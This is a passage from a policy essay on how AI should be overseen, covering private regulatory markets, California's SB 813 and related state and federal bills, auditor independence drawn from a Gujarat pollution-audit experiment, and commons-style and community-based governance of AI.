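The ten-person firm might benefit from this arrangement. If a private regulator spent €1 million on a way to test applicant-ranking programs and used it for 200 clients, each client's share would be €5,000. The firm would pay a fee instead of bearing most of the fixed cost F itself, and it could choose another regulator if the first one's methods didn't suit it.

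American hospitals already work under a similar system. To be paid by Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, a hospital must meet federal standards. Either a state agency or a private accreditor approved by Medicare checks that it does, and hospitals choose and pay the accreditor. A 2018 study in the medical journal BMJ, by Miranda Lam, Jose Figueroa and colleagues, compared about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients treated for one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals that state agencies had inspected. For six kinds of surgery, the figure was 2.4% in both groups. Private oversight did about as well as public oversight, but it didn't produce the large improvement in quality that Hadfield hopes competition will bring. The two groups of hospitals also differ in ways that the study could only partly adjust for.

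Competition can also make overseers lenient. In the United States, bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed. She claims only that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones. How well the threat works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a private regulator earns €2 million a year and expects to keep its licence for ten more years, so the licence is worth about €20 million. Going easy on clients would bring in an extra €1 million this year. If d is the chance that the government notices and revokes the licence, leniency pays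 when

€1 million > d × €20 million

that is, when d is below 5%. Cars crash often enough for officials to spot a careless regulator. A frontier model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pass careless tests for years before anyone found out.

Private regulators would also have too few clients among frontier AI developers. If three regulators divided six developers equally, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its business. With so few regulators, the government might also hesitate to carry out its main threat against one. After a criminal indictment helped destroy the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, only four large accounting firms were left, and in 2005 prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, instead of indicting it. Private regulation suits hiring software, which has many suppliers and measurable results, better than the frontier models that Hadfield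 and Clark's argument begins with.

### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 started out close to a regulatory market. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and certified systems would have had civil immunity for the harm they caused. The immunity would have been a powerful reason to get certified, but it would also have removed lawsuits, which are one way to discover that a certifier has done its job badly.

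Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach but warned lawmakers against deciding too early which regulations should exist and who should certify companies. By January 2026, the bill called for a new state commission to choose the verifiers, according to the analysis in California Legislature's *SB 813*. The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 includes neither the immunity nor the commission.

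The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The agency must also state that it does not endorse any system.

When the agency drafts the criteria, it must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, and it may consult start-ups, unions and consumer groups. The White House Accord has no such requirement.

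On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, its conflict-of-interest rules include a ban on taking a job with a company while auditing it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive she saw the laws as a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". Until then, SB 813 could fail for lack of customers. Companies with something to hide will avoid assessments, and a small firm will pay for one only if buyers or courts give it some weight.

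### Connecticut's pilot and a bill in Congress

Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in May 2026, offers companies a slightly stronger incentive. Those that pass verification get a seal of approval and evidence they can use if they are sued, according to Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of law. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. That is enough for a trial, but the limit also protects the first five from competition.

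Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) directs the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot by 31 January 2029. The researchers may consider how many companies took part and what happened to innovation, and they must recommend how Connecticut and other states could recognize each other's verifiers. Recognition would matter most to small firms, which could then pay for one assessment instead of one per state. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a study of whether such a system is feasible.

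The most demanding version is in Congress. After publishing their draft in June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the states' definition of a frontier model but sorts developers into two tiers, based on the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
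- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Licensed verifiers must also assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

These tests narrow a gap in the state laws, which give lighter duties to a laboratory that has billions from investors but low sales. Under the bill, a laboratory that had spent $1 billion would need only about $17 million in annual sales to be in the first tier, though one with no sales would still fall outside it.

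A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put their warnings in writing. But the bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unless the Commerce Department defines this more precisely, each verifier would have to decide how many lives a useful model may put at risk, a decision Hadfield wanted elected governments to make.

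The bill would also override state laws on auditing, risk disclosure and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. The country could end up with more assessors but fewer regulators, since a single federal department would license all the assessors. The bill was still in committee in September.

### Who should choose the auditor

SB 813 lets a company pay its own verifier as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests this protection is too weak. The state requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' smoke and wastewater and report to the regulator. Factories used to choose and pay the auditors themselves.

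Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 factories picked at random, and left another 240 under the old rules. For the first group:

- The regulator assigned auditors at random.
- A central fund paid them a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
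- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking it. Factories audited under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so lack of skill doesn't explain the false readings.

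Even when an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, the auditor knows that the client can hire somebody else next year, which creates pressure to please the client. SB 813 leaves that pressure in place, and so does the FRONTIER Act for its yearly audits. Regulatory markets are even more exposed to it because they rely on clients' freedom to switch.

A government could keep many verifiers and still remove the pressure on them to please the developers they audit. Every developer would pay into a fund, and one office would draw each developer's verifier at random. This would centralize the assignment of verifiers so that the rest of the system could stay independent. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, which would remove much of the incentive that Hadfield wants a market to provide, though they could still compete for licences by being accurate.

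The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. It also concerned smoke, which a second technician can measure again. A second reviewer could check a sepsis model's false alarms in a similar way, but there is no accepted way to measure the risk that a frontier model will escape its developer's control.

### Water courts, doctors and insurers

Other designs rely on organizations that already exist. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* starts from Ostrom's later work on fisheries, forests and irrigation. Farmers in eastern Spain have shared scarce water for nearly a thousand years. An association of irrigators on each canal divides up its water and monitors its members. Above them, a water court has met every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities.

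For AI, this means letting the people who use a system set the conditions for its use. Oncologists discover a cancer program's errors by using it, so no central regulator could know them in advance. A medical licensing body could refuse to approve practices that rely on tools its members think unsafe. An insurer could charge doctors more if they ignore professional norms, and a hospital could refuse to buy software that doesn't meet them. Governments would handle a few higher-level matters, such as theft of frontier models and limits on dangerous abilities. The essay acknowledges that none of this would reduce companies' power over frontier models, but predicts that those companies would have to satisfy many authorities instead of capturing one.

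Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for shared resources tend to have eight features. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies them to data, models and computing power. Suppose five small hospitals pool their patient records to test a sepsis model. They would need:

1. clear boundaries, so everyone knows which hospitals belong and which records they share
2. rules that suit local conditions and match what each hospital gives to what it gets
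3. a say for the members in changing those rules
4. monitors who are members or answer to them
5. penalties that start small, such as a warning before exclusion
6. a quick and cheap way to settle disputes
7. a government that accepts their right to organize, here through privacy law
8. for larger systems, several layers, such as local pools inside a national network

If five hospitals each have about 51 cases in six months, pooling them gives about 255 cases and reduces the margin of error on the share of cases caught from ten points to under five. But the pooled result is an average, so it could hide that the model is useless at one hospital because its laboratory is slow.

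Unlike irrigation water, a data set isn't used up when it's shared, but somebody has to clean the records, document them and keep them secure. A hospital that skips this work still benefits from the published result. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* lists such free-riding among the main dangers, along with "openwashing", where a company calls its model open but withholds parts that others would need to study it. The biggest obstacle is computing power. No group of hospitals can pool enough to train a frontier model, so collective control is much more realistic for test data than for the models.

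### Passing the forms along

Sceptics reply that such bodies often just pass on compliance demands. A bank that must answer for its software sends the supplier a questionnaire based on the law, the insurer asks for the same answers, and neither learns anything about how the software behaves. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh studied American insurers that cover data breaches and described them as "compliance managers" because they increasingly tell clients how to comply with privacy law. This can help a small client that has no lawyer, but the insurer's advice is standard and doesn't draw on local knowledge.

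Answering to many overseers can also take a small supplier more time than answering to one. If the ten-person firm has 30 customers and each sends a different questionnaire that takes 25 hours, the firm needs 750 hours to complete them, nearly five months of one person's time. A single common form would take 25 hours. Large suppliers can tell customers to accept a standard pack of documents or buy elsewhere, so a system with many authorities may favour them unless the authorities agree on a shared form.

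Insurers do more to prevent failures when they pay for them and see enough of them to learn. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company insured American boilers and sent engineers to inspect them, because explosions were common and each one cost it money. Insurers do not yet have a comparable record of AI losses, and they can also refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

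Professional bodies also have their own interests. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay pointed out that the farmers Ostrom studied needed the water to last, whereas taxi drivers might call driverless cars unsafe when their real concern is losing their jobs. Doctors judging a diagnostic program have a similar conflict. Valencia's associations avoided the problem because the people who made the rules also lost their crops if the rules were bad. This is a reason to give patients a vote alongside doctors on medical AI.

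### Local norms and the polychrome quilt

All of these designs assume that there are good reasons for AI to behave differently in different places. Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets, William Cunningham and Stanley Bileschi argue for this most fully in a 2025 paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They object to aligning every AI system with a single set of values, which they argue depends on an unstated assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They doubt this assumption, and they worry that uniform systems will provoke resistance and damage trust in institutions.

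They would treat lasting disagreement as normal and ask whether behaviour is appropriate to its setting. A joke that suits a comedy club may be out of place in a hospice, though neither setting has the wrong values. Their four principles are to ground a system's behaviour in its context, let communities customize it, keep adapting it and divide authority over it among several centres. The aim is to manage conflict well enough that groups can live together without having to agree.

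This weakens the case for uniform practice more than the case for legibility. A hospice that customizes its assistant can still record what it changed, and an inspector can check the system against the hospice's own rules. The AI can also remain predictable, but people have to state its limits separately for each setting.

The difficult cases arise when a community's norms harm outsiders or people who have little say in the community. An employer might want software that follows a local custom of not promoting mothers, and a group might want help with a weapon. Somebody has to set limits that no community can change, and people disagree about those too. The paper proposes negotiating such limits through institutions instead of deriving them from one correct ethics. Democracies already work this way, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever runs the negotiation.

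### Three public agencies and the people they consulted

Letting communities customize AI also requires institutions to hear what those communities want. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* examines what public agencies' records leave out, comparing three American cases through 22 documents.

Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a program to score families when someone reports a child to its hotline. The county's published FAQ mentions six project meetings with the community. But the participants listed in its own evaluation were mainly staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, and none of the documents show families taking part. Separate research with affected families had recorded the objection that the program treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The official documents cover data ownership and accuracy but not that objection.

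A 2022 analysis of the same county found that the program alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county took reports further. Hotline workers reduced the disparity to 9% by looking at each family's whole situation. Some of the most useful local knowledge therefore came from employees, and the county would lose their corrections if it simply followed the score.

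Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. When the council considered extending it in September 2020, the organizer Tawana Petty testified that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. A council member defended his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every possible tool. The study argues that this defense turned a charge of racial injustice into one preference to weigh against another. But the council may have understood Petty and disagreed. In 2021 Detroit began requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

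Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. According to the study, four conditions explain the result: the power to refuse exists in law before any proposal is made, the commission is independent of the police, the agency has to justify the purchase, and reviews continue every year. The study describes the refusal as binding, but the ordinance only requires the council to consider the commission's advice, so elected politicians still make the final decision.

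The study's three cases were chosen to illustrate a mechanism, so they cannot show how common it is. Its two researchers interviewed no one, and they settled disagreements by discussion without reporting how often they had agreed. Its recommendations are still practical. It proposes that agencies publish objections and demands not to use a system at all, and that governments pay for independent reviewers. Adding a space for such demands to an official form costs almost nothing, but the study argues that it will change little unless somebody outside the agency has the power to act on them.

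Oakland's commission had legal standing, but its nine members were volunteers without full-time staff to collect information from city departments. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.
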